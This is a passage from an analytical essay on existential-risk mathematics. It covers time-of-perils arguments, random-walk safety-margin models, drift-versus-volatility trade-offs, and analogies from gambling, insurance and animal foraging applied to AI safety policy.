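(He gives the figure of 160 for a later risk of 0.1 percent, but the formula gives it for 0.01 percent.) The perilous period therefore has to be short and the later risk very low. A fall from 20 percent to 1 percent would be an enormous achievement, but the value of the cut would still be below two centuries. A fall from 20 percent to 0.01 percent is a 2,000-fold reduction.

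Thorstad concludes that the case for reducing existential risk is strongest for optimists about risk. This is not quite true if the time of perils is short. The factor $r(1-r)^{N-1}$ is largest when $r = 1/N$, so if the perils last two centuries, the value of a proportional cut keeps rising until the risk reaches 50 percent. With a later risk of 0.01 percent, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth 160 centuries to a pessimist who puts that risk at 20 percent, and only 20 centuries to someone who puts it at 2 percent. If the perils last twenty centuries, the cut is worth 3 centuries to the pessimist and 14 to the other. Pessimism about present risk therefore supports the case for action only if the risk is expected to fall fairly soon.

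### Why risk might stay high

Pessimists usually think that risk is high because new technology is so destructive. Thorstad points out that future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Someone who expects risk to fall needs an argument that humanity will soon learn to manage such technologies extremely well.

One such argument appeals to wisdom. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote of a "time of perils", thought humanity's power had outgrown its wisdom, and Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity as it matures. Thorstad replies that neither explains how growing wiser would cut risk a thousandfold. A country with 5 percent of the world's people that began to act for everyone would have twenty times as many people to protect, so it might care twenty times as much about extinction. Even if risk fell in the same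 proportion, it would only drop from 20 percent to 1 percent. Voters may also well reject a government that is much more patient than they are.

Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century, so removing them would hardly change his estimate of total risk. Most of that risk comes from engineered pandemics and misaligned AI, and Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligent system able to control all life on Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but they would take millennia to build. Thorstad thinks the best argument he examines is an economic one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies spend more on safety, but he doubts that its reasoning about consumption also applies to technology.

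These objections show that some arguments for a time of perils are weak, not that the hypothesis is false. They also leave out the most relevant argument here, which Thorstad sets aside in a footnote: the possibility that AI itself will end the perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage every other risk. Such an arrangement would need an AI system that stays aligned for an extremely long time. Kulveit and colleagues might also count it as a catastrophe, since people could no longer take power back.

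### Reasons to expect a fall

Defenders of the hypothesis can be more specific than Sagan. Cheap detection and sterilisation could stop engineered pandemics. Local manufacturing would help survivors rebuild after a war, because they would not depend on long supply chains. Aligned AI could block misaligned systems and continuously enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction. Each of these is speculative, but civilisation needs to reach only one stable arrangement, and it could then stay there for a very long time.

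The hypothesis can also raise the value of reducing risk even if it's unlikely to be true. Suppose someone gives a 99 percent chance to a permanent risk of 20 percent a century, and a 1 percent chance to two centuries at that risk followed by a risk of 0.01 percent a century. A 10 percent cut in this century's risk is then worth 1.7 centuries, compared with 0.1 if the 20 percent risk were certain to be permanent, and 94 percent of the 1.7 comes from the possibility that the risk falls. If the later risk were one in a million a century instead, the cut would be worth about 160 centuries.

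A sceptic can answer by giving the time of perils hypothesis a smaller probability. If that probability is 1 in 100,000, a safe era with a risk of 0.01 percent adds almost nothing. The hypothesis's prior probability therefore matters, and there are reasonable considerations for setting it higher or lower.

One argument for the time of perils is that anyone who thinks risk is high today has already accepted that it rose sharply, since humanity could hardly have survived for 300,000 years at a risk of 20 percent a century. It then seems odd to treat a later fall as far-fetched. Many dangers to individuals, such as infections, rise and then pass, and hardly anyone lives for long with a one-in-five chance of dying in each period. A return to the natural level of about 1 in 10,000 would be enough for the bottom row of Thorstad's table.

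On the other side, the argument needs risk to fall soon, fall very far and stay low. If risk moves in cycles, it will rise again. If it changes rarely and abruptly, the current level is the best predictor of future risk. A civilisation that survives a dangerous technology still has that technology, unlike a patient who has recovered from an infection. General considerations like these can justify giving the hypothesis more than a token probability, but not much more, because the danger depends on particular technologies and institutions.

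### A constant rate that nobody knows

Uncertainty can also make risk appear to fall. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) compares giving a million dollars to people in extreme poverty with spending it to improve humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years. He assumes that the second option improves that chance by 2 in 100 trillion, a figure he considers far too pessimistic.

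After the first thousand years, events that cancel the benefit arrive at a constant rate. Such an event could be a later catastrophe or, if humanity has already died out, the rise of another civilisation in its place. If humanity settles other stars, reducing risk is the better option when this rate is below 0.018 percent a year, or about 1.8 percent a century. If humanity stays on Earth, the rate has to be below 4 in 100 million a year.

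The results are extremely sensitive to the rate. If people settle the stars and the rate is 0.1 percent a year, reducing risk does about a thousandth as much good as the cash. If the rate is one in a million a year, it does about 158 million times as much. The low rates therefore dominate an average over the possible rates. Tarsney assigns a probability of only one in a thousand to space settlement and, given settlement, one in a thousand to a rate of one in a million or less. Reducing risk still does at least 158 times as much good as the cash on average.

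He also notes that uncertainty about the rate makes it effectively fall over time, as in the earlier example of an analyst with two possible hazards. In another case, every constant risk between 0 and 100 percent a century is equally likely. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 in 2 in the first century. Given survival to that point, it is 1 in 3 in the second century and 1 in 11 in the tenth. The chance of surviving $n$ centuries is $1/(n+1)$, which shrinks so slowly that the expected number of centuries survived is infinite.

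This apparent fall is not enough on its own to save the pessimist's argument. For every constant risk, cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is worth $fv$, so the average over all possible risks is also $fv$. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, even though the expected future is infinitely long. The value stays finite because worlds with longer futures have less risk to remove. Multiplying the average risk by the average length of the future ignores this relationship and gives an infinite value.

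Tarsney gets a large value because in his model the improvement over the first thousand years doesn't depend on the rate afterwards. A dangerous millennium can come before a very safe era in the same world, which is effectively a time of perils. He makes the rate constant partly because this assumption works against his own position, and he says any time of perils would probably be mostly over in a thousand years.

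He is also uneasy about the result because most of the expected value may depend on a combination of assumptions with a joint probability of around $10^{-18}$, and many people doubt that anyone should act on chances that small. With more generous estimates, that probability may be nearer $10^{-8}$.

### Twenty combinations of risk and value

Instead of arguing for one path, Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, combines four paths for risk with five for value. Value may stay constant, grow in proportion to time or to its square or cube, or follow a *logistic* curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The table gives the value of lowering extinction risk by 0.01 percent of its level for five years, measured in years of today's world:

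| Risk | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| One perilous period | 0.009 | 0.9 | 180 | 55,000 | 8,600 |
| Two perilous periods | 0.007 | 0.7 | 150 | 44,000 | 7,000 |
| Exponentially falling | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 200 |

If value is constant, a time of perils makes the cut in risk about 18 times as valuable. With cubic growth the factor is about 160,000, because most of the value then lies in centuries that humanity reaches only if the world becomes safer. A second perilous period reduces the value by only about a fifth. So a defender of the argument doesn't need to show that today's perils are the last, provided later ones are few and no worse.

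The gain in the constant-value column is modest partly because the later era still carries some risk. In a worked example by Muñoz Morán, the annual risk falls after a century from 0.22 percent to an arbitrarily chosen 0.01 percent. That is still about 1 percent a century, the top row of Thorstad's table. At that rate, a civilisation's chance of lasting a million years is about 4 in $10^{44}$. Someone who finds this absurdly low will think that the table understates the gain from a time of perils.

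Muñoz Morán also proves that the expected value of the future is finite for all five value paths if the risk settles at any level above zero. The proof doesn't cover a risk that tends to zero, as the average risk does for a margin with positive or zero drift.

### The argument with a moving margin

The running example survives forever with a probability of 63 percent, and the average risk among the worlds that are still alive falls quickly:

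| Century | Chance of catastrophe, given survival so far |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.006% |

The model produces a time of perils without assuming that danger ends after $N$ centuries. Its drift and volatility are the same in every year, yet by about the ninth century the risk has fallen to 0.01 percent, the lowest level in Thorstad's table.

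Suppose a safety programme adds 0.1 to the margin today. This cuts the first century's risk by about a ninth, from 32.1 to 28.5 percent, and raises the chance of surviving forever from 63.2 to 66.7 percent. If the future can last at most a million years and every century has the same value, the programme is worth about 350 centuries. Under a constant hazard, the same proportional cut in the first century's risk is worth a ninth of a century.

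Tracking the margin also distinguishes between ways of saving a world that the hazard models treat alike. In Thorstad's formula, a world that escapes catastrophe this century has the same prospects as any other survivor. In the running example, the average world that survives the first century has a 93 percent chance of lasting forever, but one rescued at the last moment and lifted to a margin of 0.1 has less than a 10 percent chance. Emergency measures that stop a disaster but leave the world fragile are therefore worth much less than the formula suggests.

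Muñoz Morán's doubts about *persistence*, or how long a programme's effect lasts, apply here too. He suspects that effects rarely last more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and somebody else would probably have taken a similar step later. The running example assumes that a gain of 0.1 lasts a thousand years unless the world fails first. If others would have made the same gain ten years later, the programme helps only the worlds that would have failed because of the delay.

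#### The sign of the drift

These results don't prove the time of perils hypothesis, because they depend on the disputed assumption that drift is positive. With zero or negative drift, the same model makes catastrophe certain. Thorstad's objections therefore apply to the assumption about drift. The claim that technology will become ever more destructive is a reason to expect negative drift (or growing volatility), while the hopes for wisdom and better institutions are reasons to expect positive drift.

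This is still some progress, because positive drift is a more modest claim than a sudden 2,000-fold fall in risk. Thorstad asks how any single change could make the world so much safer. In a model with a margin, no single change has to, because a steady gain of 2 percent of today's margin each year is enough if it continues.

Keeping the drift positive would be difficult. Thorstad's 2023 paper describes long-term safety as a coordination problem between generations, since each would bear only a small part of the harm from extinction and none can punish its successors for carelessness. If the risk this century is one in ten, it would take about a hundred thousand later centuries with no risk to bring the average risk per century down to one in a million. With a margin, one bad century matters less because later generations inherit a reserve, but they still have to keep the drift positive.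 If positive drift lasted for a thousand years, leaving a typical world with a margin of 21, and then stopped, half of such worlds would fail within the next 24,000 years, and all of them would fail eventually.

Surviving for a while is weak evidence about the sign of the drift. If an analyst assigns equal probability to drifts of 0.02 and −0.02, a century of survival raises the probability of the positive drift to 84 percent. If the alternative is zero drift, survival raises it only to 64 percent, because a world that is slowly becoming safer looks much like one with no trend for a long time.

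### Zero drift

The case of zero drift shows that catastrophe can be certain even when the expected survival time is infinite.

With the running example's margin and volatility, a driftless world's chance of surviving $t$ years is about $4/\sqrt{t}$ when $t$ is large. The expected survival time is the sum of the chances of being alive in each successive year, and when those chances shrink like $1/\sqrt{t}$, their sum grows like $\sqrt{t}$ without limit:

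| Horizon | Chance of surviving that long | Expected years survived by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 38% | 58 |
| 10,000 years | 4.0% | 770 |
| 1 million years | 0.4% | 8,000 |
| 100 trillion years | 0.00004% | 80 million |

The last row uses the date at which, in Tarsney's estimate, the last stars burn out.

More generally, if the hazard approaches $c/t$ for a positive constant $c$, catastrophe is certain, but the expected survival time is infinite when $c$ is at most 1. For a driftless margin, $c$ is one half. If every constant risk is equally likely, $c$ is 1, the largest value for which the expected survival time is infinite.

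In Thorstad's simple model, the expected value of the future is finite because the probability of survival falls so fast, not because extinction is certain. If each year has the same value, a driftless world has infinite expected future value even though it is certain to go extinct.

An infinite expected value is little help in making decisions, because it implies that any increase in the margin is worth any finite sacrifice. A time limit makes the values finite, but the benefit of a larger margin then depends almost entirely on the limit. Raising the margin from 1 to 1.1 adds about 4 expected years within the first century and about 790 within the first million years.

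Very few worlds also account for much of the long expected future. About half of the 8,000 years expected in the first million come from the 0.4 percent of worlds that survive the whole period. Survivors contribute the same share at longer horizons, so at 100 trillion years, half of the expected value depends on 4 worlds in 10 million. Tarsney worries about this dependence on tiny probabilities, which arises here from a simple random walk, without any assumptions about space travel.

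Tarsney suggests testing such cases by ignoring the best and worst outcomes up to some small probability and seeing whether the decision changes. If we ignore the luckiest 1 percent of driftless worlds, the rest survive for about 1,600 years on average, and if we ignore the luckiest 10 percent, the average falls to 150 years. With positive drift, the infinite value is much more robust, because 63 percent of worlds in the running example survive forever.

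When the drift is close to zero, small differences in it greatly change the expected survival time. With negative drift the expected time is $x/|\mu|$, which is 50 years at a drift of −0.02, 1,000 years at −0.001 and 100,000 years at −0.00001. At a drift of +0.001, about 5 percent of worlds survive forever, so the expected time is infinite. Nobody could measure a safety trend accurately enough to tell these cases apart, so an expected-value argument that relies on the very long run depends on a practically unknowable number. A constant hazard of sudden catastrophe, however small, would make the expected time finite in every case.

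### Perils that end at random

The perils may also end because of an event, such as a lasting treaty or AI that can reliably guard against other dangers. Thorstad fixes the date in advance. A more natural assumption is that such an event occurs at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per year, so the perils last $1/\lambda$ years on average and the chance that they continue beyond $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$.

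Catastrophe happens if the margin reaches zero while the perils continue. If it would reach zero at time $T$, the chance that the perils are still going is $e^{-\lambda T}$, so the probability of catastrophe is the average of $e^{-\lambda T}$, with worlds that never reach zero counting as 0. A fair game gives this average, as it did for the gambler's ruin. The task is to find a positive number $k$ for which $e^{-\lambda t - kX}$ neither rises nor falls on average. Over a short time $dt$, its average changes by a factor of

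$$\exp\left(-\lambda\,dt - k\mu\,dt + \tfrac{1}{2}k^2\sigma^2\,dt\right).$$

The exponent is zero when $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2k^2 - \mu k - \lambda = 0$. The game starts at $e^{-kx}$ and is worth $e^{-\lambda T}$ when the margin reaches zero, so taking the positive solution gives

$$P = \exp\left(-\frac{x\left(\mu + \sqrt{\mu^2 + 2\lambda\sigma^2}\right)}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

With zero drift and $\lambda = 0.02$, the perils last 50 years on average and the chance of catastrophe is 36.8 percent. This happens to be the same chance as in the running example, where the drift is 0.02 and the perils never formally end. Doubling $\lambda$ to 0.04 lowers the chance to 24.3 percent.

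Under a constant hazard $h$, catastrophe and safety are in a simple race, and the chance that catastrophe comes first is $h/(h+\lambda)$. A hazard of 1.16 percent a year matches the driftless margin when the perils last 50 years on average. For other lengths the two models give different answers:

| Average length of the perils | Drift 0.02 | Drift 0 | Drift −0.02 | Constant hazard of 1.16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
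| 1 year | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.14% | 1.2% |
| 5 years | 2.5% | 4.2% | 6.7% | 5.5% |
| 25 years | 14% | 24% | 37% | 23% |
| 50 years | 20% | 37% | 54% | 37% |
| 500 years | 34% | 73% | 91% | 85% |

The models differ most when the time of perils is short, because a margin of 1 takes time to run out. Shortening an already short time of perils therefore reduces risk by a larger proportion in the margin model. Cutting its average length from 5 years to 2.5 lowers the risk in the driftless world from 4.2 to 1.1 percent, but only halves the risk under a constant hazard.

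A very long time of perils is also less deadly when the world has a margin. If the period lasts 10,000 years on average, a driftless world has a 6.8 percent chance of reaching safety, compared with 0.9 percent under the constant hazard, because some worlds move far enough from the boundary by chance to survive until the period ends.

As in the version with a fixed date, greater pessimism makes a proportional cut in risk more valuable only up to a point. Under a constant hazard, cutting $h$ by a given fraction for as long as the perils last does the most good when $h$ equals $\lambda$, where the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent. Above that level, a more pessimistic estimate makes the same cut less valuable.

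A random end gives even a world with negative drift a chance of permanent safety, so positive drift is not the only way to get a time of perils. But $\lambda$ is as much an assumption as the sign of the drift, and if $\lambda$ is zero, the earlier results apply. The chance of catastrophe also depends on the spread of possible end dates. If the perils lasted exactly 50 years, the driftless world's chance of catastrophe would be 48 percent instead of 37, because a random end comes before year 50 in 63 percent of worlds.

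The formula also assumes, doubtfully it seems, that the perils are equally likely to end whatever the margin. Governments in the middle of a crisis may be too distrustful to agree on anything permanent. If the perils can end only while the margin is above 1, the driftless world's chance of catastrophe rises from 37 to 50 percent. On the other hand, governments may need a near miss before they reach a settlement. If the perils can end only while the margin is below 1, the chance is 65 percent, because governments that wait for a crisis have less time left to act.

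## Deciding between lower volatility and better drift

Until something ends the perils, a government with a limited safety budget can spend it on a larger margin, a better trend or smaller fluctuations. If the drift is positive, the hitting probability gives an exchange rate between them:

$$\ln P = -\frac{2\mu x}{\sigma^2}.$$

The chance of catastrophe depends on the square of volatility, so cutting volatility by 1 percent has about the same effect as raising either drift or margin by 2 percent. In the running example, cutting volatility by 10 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 36.8 to 29.1 percent, while raising either drift or margin by 10 percent lowers it only to 33.3 percent.

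An *elasticity* is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of $P$ is $-2\mu x/\sigma^2$ for both drift and margin. For volatility, it is twice as large and has the opposite sign. The two-for-one rate therefore holds for every positive drift, but the benefit varies. A 1 percent cut in volatility removes about 2 percent of the risk in the running example. It removes about 10 percent if the margin is 5, though the risk is then much smaller, and about 0.1 percent if the drift is 0.001.

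For a proportional margin, lower volatility also raises the drift, because $s^2/2$ is subtracted from it. In the running example, if the margin is the logarithm of a resource that grows at 4 percent a year, cutting volatility by 10 percent lowers the risk to 23 percent.

Changes that have the same effect on the total risk can differ in how soon they work. Each of these lowers the chance that catastrophe ever happens to 33.3 percent:

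| Change to the running example | First 10 years | First 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 32.1% | 36.8% |
| Margin 10% larger | 4.6% | 28.5% | 33.3% |
| Volatility 4.7% lower | 5.4% | 29.1% | 33.3% |
| Drift 10% higher | 6.3% | 29.6% | 33.3% |

Extra drift needs time to accumulate, so someone who worries mainly about the next decade should prefer the extra margin.

### A cost rule

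A 1 percent cut in volatility is a better use of money than a 1 percent gain in drift if it costs less than twice as much. As the cheaper options run out, a planner should keep shifting money toward the better use until the cut in volatility costs twice as much as the gain in drift.

Percentage comparisons can mislead when drift is small, because a 10 percent increase in drift then adds almost nothing. With a drift of 0.001, a research programme that adds 0.002 a year triples the drift, and volatility would have to fall by 42 percent to match it. It is safer to compare the costs of absolute changes. Near the running example, a permanent cut of 0.01 in volatility, a permanent gain of 0.002 a year in drift and a single gain of 0.1 in margin are worth about the same.

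Many measures change drift and volatility together. A measure that multiplies drift by $a$ and volatility by $b$ lowers the risk only if $a$ is greater than $b^2$. A 10 percent cut in volatility therefore lowers the risk if it reduces drift by less than 19 percent.

Insurers face this trade when they buy reinsurance, which passes part of their risk and part of their income to another company. Bäuerle and Bayraktar (2012), in *A Note on Applications of Stochastic Ordering to Control Problems*, give a formula for the share of risk an insurer should keep. Suppose the running example describes an insurer, and passing on all its risk would cost 0.03 a year, turning its drift of 0.02 into −0.01:

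| Share of risk kept | Drift | Volatility | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.02 | 0.2 | 37% |
| 67% | 0.01 | 0.133 | 32% |
| 50% | 0.005 | 0.1 | 37% |
| 40% | 0.002 | 0.08 | 54% |
| 33% | 0 | 0.067 | 100% |

The best policy halves the drift to cut volatility by a third. Giving up more drift for even lower volatility is dangerous because the insurer ends up very stable but with no upward trend. A rule that made every AI laboratory use the same slow, familiar methods could have the same effect if it suppressed both surprises and progress.

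Accepting more volatility can also reduce the chance of ruin. In another of Bäuerle and Bayraktar's examples, the insurer can invest in a risky asset whose returns are independent of the insurance claims. A small investment always helps if the asset's average return is positive, because the added drift is proportional to the sum invested, while the added variance is proportional to its square. If the asset returns 5 percent a year with a volatility of 0.3, the insurer in the running example minimizes its chance of ruin by investing about 0.38. This raises its volatility by 15 percent, nearly doubles its drift and lowers its chance of ruin to 23 percent.

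It also matters which shocks a measure removes. The diffusion formula gives these results when a measure trims the steps of the running example's yearly coin toss by 0.02:

| Steps | Drift | Volatility | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.22 or −0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 37% |
| +0.20 or −0.16 (both trimmed) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 29% |
| +0.22 or −0.16 (setbacks trimmed) | 0.03 | 0.19 | 19% |
| +0.20 or −0.18 (gains trimmed) | 0.01 | 0.19 | 57% |

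The last two rows have the same volatility, but one has three times the risk of the other. So knowing that a policy has made AI development more predictable is not enough to conclude that it has made the world safer.

### When more volatility helps

The two-for-one rate assumes that the drift is positive. With zero drift and no upper boundary, volatility affects the timing of catastrophe but not its probability. Half of worlds fail within 220 years if the volatility is 0.1, within 55 years if it is 0.2, and within 14 years if it is 0.4. If an upper boundary is added at 2, the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent at any volatility.

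If the drift is negative, lower volatility can make catastrophe more likely. With a drift of −0.02 and an upper boundary at 2, raising the volatility from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the chance of catastrophe from 73 to 56 percent. The drift pulls the process towards zero, and higher volatility makes it more likely that a large favourable shock will carry it to the upper boundary first.

The result changes if survival doesn't require reaching an upper boundary. The world may only need to last until a fixed date, or until a settlement that is equally likely to arrive in any year. With a drift of −0.02 and a starting margin of 1, the chances of survival are:

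| Volatility | Must reach a margin of 2 | Must last exactly 100 years | Must last until a random date, 100 years away on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 8.5% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 12.7% | 31% |
| 0.4 | 44% | 11.0% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 7.4% | 14% |

In the first case, more volatility always helps, although it can never raise the chance of success above 50 percent. With a fixed deadline, the best constant volatility is about 0.22. Without volatility the world would fail in year 50, so it needs favorable shocks to last a century, but large shocks would probably destroy it sooner. With a random date, volatility always hurts. The settlement may arrive before year 50 even if the world declines steadily, and shocks could destroy the world before it arrives.

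The curvature of the survival probability explains all three patterns. *Risk-Sensitive Foraging* (McNamara and Houston, 1992), a review of how animals should respond to variable food supplies, uses *Jensen's inequality*, which implies that a fair gamble does harm on average when each extra unit is worth less than the last, and helps when each is worth more.

In the running example, a margin of 1 gives a 63 percent chance of permanent survival. A fair bet that moves the margin to 0.5 or 1.5 lowers that chance to 59 percent, because losing half a unit reduces it by more than winning half a unit increases it. With a drift of −0.02 and an upper boundary at 2, the same bet raises the chance of success from 27 to 32 percent. With a fixed deadline and negative drift, the survival probability is convex at low margins and concave at high ones, so the right amount of risk depends on the current margin.

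### Choosing an action at every margin

People can also change policy as the margin changes. *Continuous-Time Red and Black* (Pestien and Sudderth, 1985) solves this problem for a player who starts between 0 and 1 and wants to reach 1 before going broke at 0. At every moment the player chooses a drift $\mu$ and a volatility $\sigma$ from a set that may depend on the current position. The player maximises the chance of success by always choosing the pair with the highest $\mu/\sigma^2$. The theorem requires that this maximum exists at each position and that the resulting drift and volatility are bounded, measurable functions of position.

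Bäuerle and Bayraktar give a short proof for a closely related problem, minimising the chance of ever falling to a lower boundary. They measure time by accumulated variance, so their clock runs faster when shocks are larger. On this clock every policy has a volatility of 1 and a drift of $\mu/\sigma^2$. If two policies receive the same shocks, the margin under the one that always has the highest ratio never drops below the margin under the other. The speed of the clock affects when the margin reaches a boundary but not which boundary it reaches first, so the highest ratio gives the lowest chance of ruin. The proof also requires the volatility to stay above zero and the best ratio to vary smoothly enough with the margin.

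A policy with better drift can therefore be worse. With no upper boundary, a drift of 0.03 with a volatility of 0.3 gives a 51 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 37 percent in the running example. When every option has negative drift, the highest ratio is the one closest to zero. With an upper boundary at 2, a drift of −0.03 with a volatility of 0.4 gives a 59 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 73 percent for a drift of −0.02 with a volatility of 0.2.

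The ratio $\mu/\sigma^2$ is no longer enough to decide between options when the date matters. *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time* shows that a player who must reach the goal by a deadline should maximise both $\sigma$ and $\mu/\sigma^2$, if one choice does both. The highest volatility maximises both when the drift is fixed and negative. When the drift is fixed and positive, raising $\sigma$ lowers $\mu/\sigma^2$, so the theorem gives no answer.

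*Bankruptcy and Expected Utility Maximization* (Dutta, 1991) studies an agent who discounts the future and wants to postpone bankruptcy. The same mathematics applies to a world whose perils end at a constant rate, with that rate in place of the discount rate. The agent should keep the same combination of drift and variance at every level of wealth. As the discount rate approaches zero, the best combination becomes the one with the highest ratio of drift to variance.

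Dutta also compares this agent with one who values income along the way. As the second agent becomes richer, it accepts more variance, or a lower average gain together with a lower ratio. Both agents' chances of failure fall towards zero as their wealth grows, but the survival maximiser's chance falls faster. A society that wants AI's benefits as well as its own survival might similarly take more risks as its safety margin grows.

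#### Bold play

The theorem generalises a much older result about casinos. In *red and black*, a gambler makes even-money bets until reaching a target or going broke. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must*, an exposition based on the 1965 book by Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage, compares two strategies. In *timid play* the gambler stakes one dollar every time, and in *bold play* the gambler stakes everything, or whatever is needed to reach the target if that is less.

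A gambler who has 50 dollars and needs 100 has these chances of success:

| Chance of winning each bet | Bet 1 dollar | Bet 2 dollars | Bet everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 1.8% | 12% | 48% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 98% | 88% | 52% |

Making smaller bets makes the outcome depend more on the odds and less on luck, which helps a gambler with an edge and hurts one without. Raising the randomness parameter in Park and Tegmark's conflict model helps the weaker side for the same reason.

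Random's *Optimal Strategies* proves that no strategy beats bold play when the odds are unfavourable, but that infinitely many others equal it. For instance, a gambler with 25 dollars can play boldly for 50 and then stake it all. According to *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* (Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth, 1972), betting as much as allowed remains optimal if the casino's limit is a half, a third or another unit fraction of the target, but it may not be for many limits in between. "Take the largest risk available" is therefore not a safe rule, even for a gambler who is certain to be at a disadvantage.

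If the odds are favourable and bets can be arbitrarily small, no strategy is best, because smaller bets always bring the chance of success closer to 100 percent. A safety planner facing positive drift would likewise keep cutting volatility if doing so had no drawbacks. Dutta rules this out by assuming some variance always remains, which seems realistic for AI.

### Hungry birds and failing firms

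Biologists have tested a version of this reasoning on animals. In a model David Stephens published in 1981, a small bird must store enough energy by dusk to survive a winter night. It can choose between a steady food source and a variable one with the same average. The bird should choose the steady source if the average is enough to last the night. Otherwise, only the variable source gives it a chance of surviving. Ecologists call this the *energy budget rule*.

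*Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) describes an experiment with yellow-eyed juncos, which are small songbirds. One feeding station always gave four seeds, and the other gave one or seven with equal probability. At 19°C the birds preferred the steady station, and at 1°C, when they needed more energy, they preferred the variable one.

The wider evidence for the budget rule is mixed. Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 studies and found that when the amount of food varied, animals were usually risk-averse and sometimes indifferent. Their preference depended on their energy budget in only some of the studies. When the delay before food varied, animals always preferred the variable option, which the budget rule alone does not explain.

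Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015) argue in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity* that some of the negative results are weak evidence against the rule, because the choice matters little when the animal is far from the threshold. Suppose a bird needs 1 unit of energy and can choose between a steady source and a variable one with the same average and a spread of 0.33. Choosing the variable source lowers its chance of survival by 38 percentage points when the average is 1.1, but by only 6 points when the average is 1.5. Many of the negative results came from larger species, for which one poor day is less dangerous. This defence is reasonable, but it also makes the rule harder to refute.

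The bird can improve its chance of survival by switching sources during the day. McNamara and Houston report that the best policy is to use the less variable source whenever the reserve plus the expected gain before dusk exceeds the requirement, and the more variable source otherwise. A bird that starts with this sum equal to the requirement has a 50 percent chance of survival if it must keep to one source. If it can switch, and one source is four times as variable as the other, its chance is 80 percent.

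These results assume that the bird can die only at night. McNamara and Houston also consider an animal that starves as soon as its reserves reach zero and does not have to build up reserves by dusk. Zero is then an absorbing boundary, and if the animal's average gain is positive, the least variable food is best at every level of reserves.

They cite an exception in which bad weather sometimes stops the animal from feeding. At very low reserves it should play safe, because any setback could kill it. At somewhat higher reserves it should take risks to build up enough to survive an interruption, and at high reserves it should play safe again. If we expect a large shock, taking risks might likewise make sense at some safety margins, even though the drift is positive.

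Economists have found a similar switch. *Linear Models of Economic Survival under Production Uncertainty* (Majumdar and Radner, 1991) studies an investor who wants only to survive, and shows that in some cases the best policy is to seek risk whenever the investor's fortune is below a critical level. Nokia's *Economic Survival Under Uncertainty* (1986), the abstract of a talk, illustrates why with an investor who must pay out a fixed sum each year and fails when the capital reaches zero. If the payment is 5 and the average return is 5 percent, the capital tends to grow when it is above 100 and shrink when it is below, so volatility helps the investor survive below 100 but hurts above it.

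A safety margin could behave the same way if a badly weakened society could not repair damage as fast as it occurred. Suppose the drift is $0.04(X - 0.5)$, which equals the running example's 0.02 at a margin of 1 but is negative below 0.5. With a volatility of 0.2 throughout, the chance of catastrophe is 31.5 percent. Doubling the volatility only below 0.5, following the Pestien–Sudderth rule, lowers the chance only slightly, to 30.9 percent. Doubling it at every margin raises the chance to 57 percent.

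### Which AI measures change which parameter

There is no established scheme for sorting AI measures by their effect on margin, drift and volatility, so this classification is an interpretation. A measure adds to the margin if it moves the world further from disaster in a single, lasting step. Examples might be installing backup controls for power grids or removing a dangerous capability from widely used systems. Steady safety research, better training for regulators and faster repair of known weaknesses improve the drift. Volatility falls if individual surprises are smaller or less correlated, for instance because hospitals and banks don't all depend on the same model.

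Nagaraj and Lee make a similar distinction in their model of AI agents in finance. They define a margin as the distance between an agent's current level of risk and its permitted limit. Ordinary fluctuations can use up this margin, and are more likely to do so when it is small relative to the fluctuations. If the agent starts to misbehave, its risk also drifts towards the limit until the monitors detect the problem and react. If the margin is 1 and misbehaviour uses up 0.1 a day, the monitors have about ten days. A larger margin therefore helps against both dangers, while faster monitoring mainly shortens the period of bad drift.

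An increase in safety research output can raise drift by a much larger percentage, because drift is the difference between gains and losses. In the calibration of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quadrupling the share of computing power devoted to safety makes safety knowledge grow 1.5 times as fast. Suppose research adds 0.06 a year to the margin and rising capability takes away 0.04. Making research 1.5 times as productive then raises drift from 0.02 to 0.05 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 37 to 8 percent. Volatility would have to fall by 37 percent to have the same effect. When large gains and losses nearly cancel, improving either one can therefore be worthwhile despite the two-for-one rate.

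Some policies are hard to classify as lowering volatility or improving drift. In a scenario Gan uses, outside assessors estimate each AI company's risk and the government caps it. The AI Futures Project judges that this regime would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. If these were lifetime probabilities in a margin model with positive drift, the same fall would require 3.2 times as much drift, 3.2 times as much margin or a 44 percent cut in volatility. Which of these the regime would achieve cannot be inferred from the two probabilities alone, which are judgments about a scenario rather than measurements. It could plausibly do some of each, since assessors might catch bad surprises before release and the cap might give research time to catch up. Changes in the pace of development can also affect all three parameters at once.

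### Who bears the gamble

Unlike a casino gambler who plays boldly and risks only their own money, a company or country that gambles with AI also risks the lives of people who have not consented.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) shows why a competitor might want to gamble. In its model, the chance that the side behind in capability wins, when both sides pause, is

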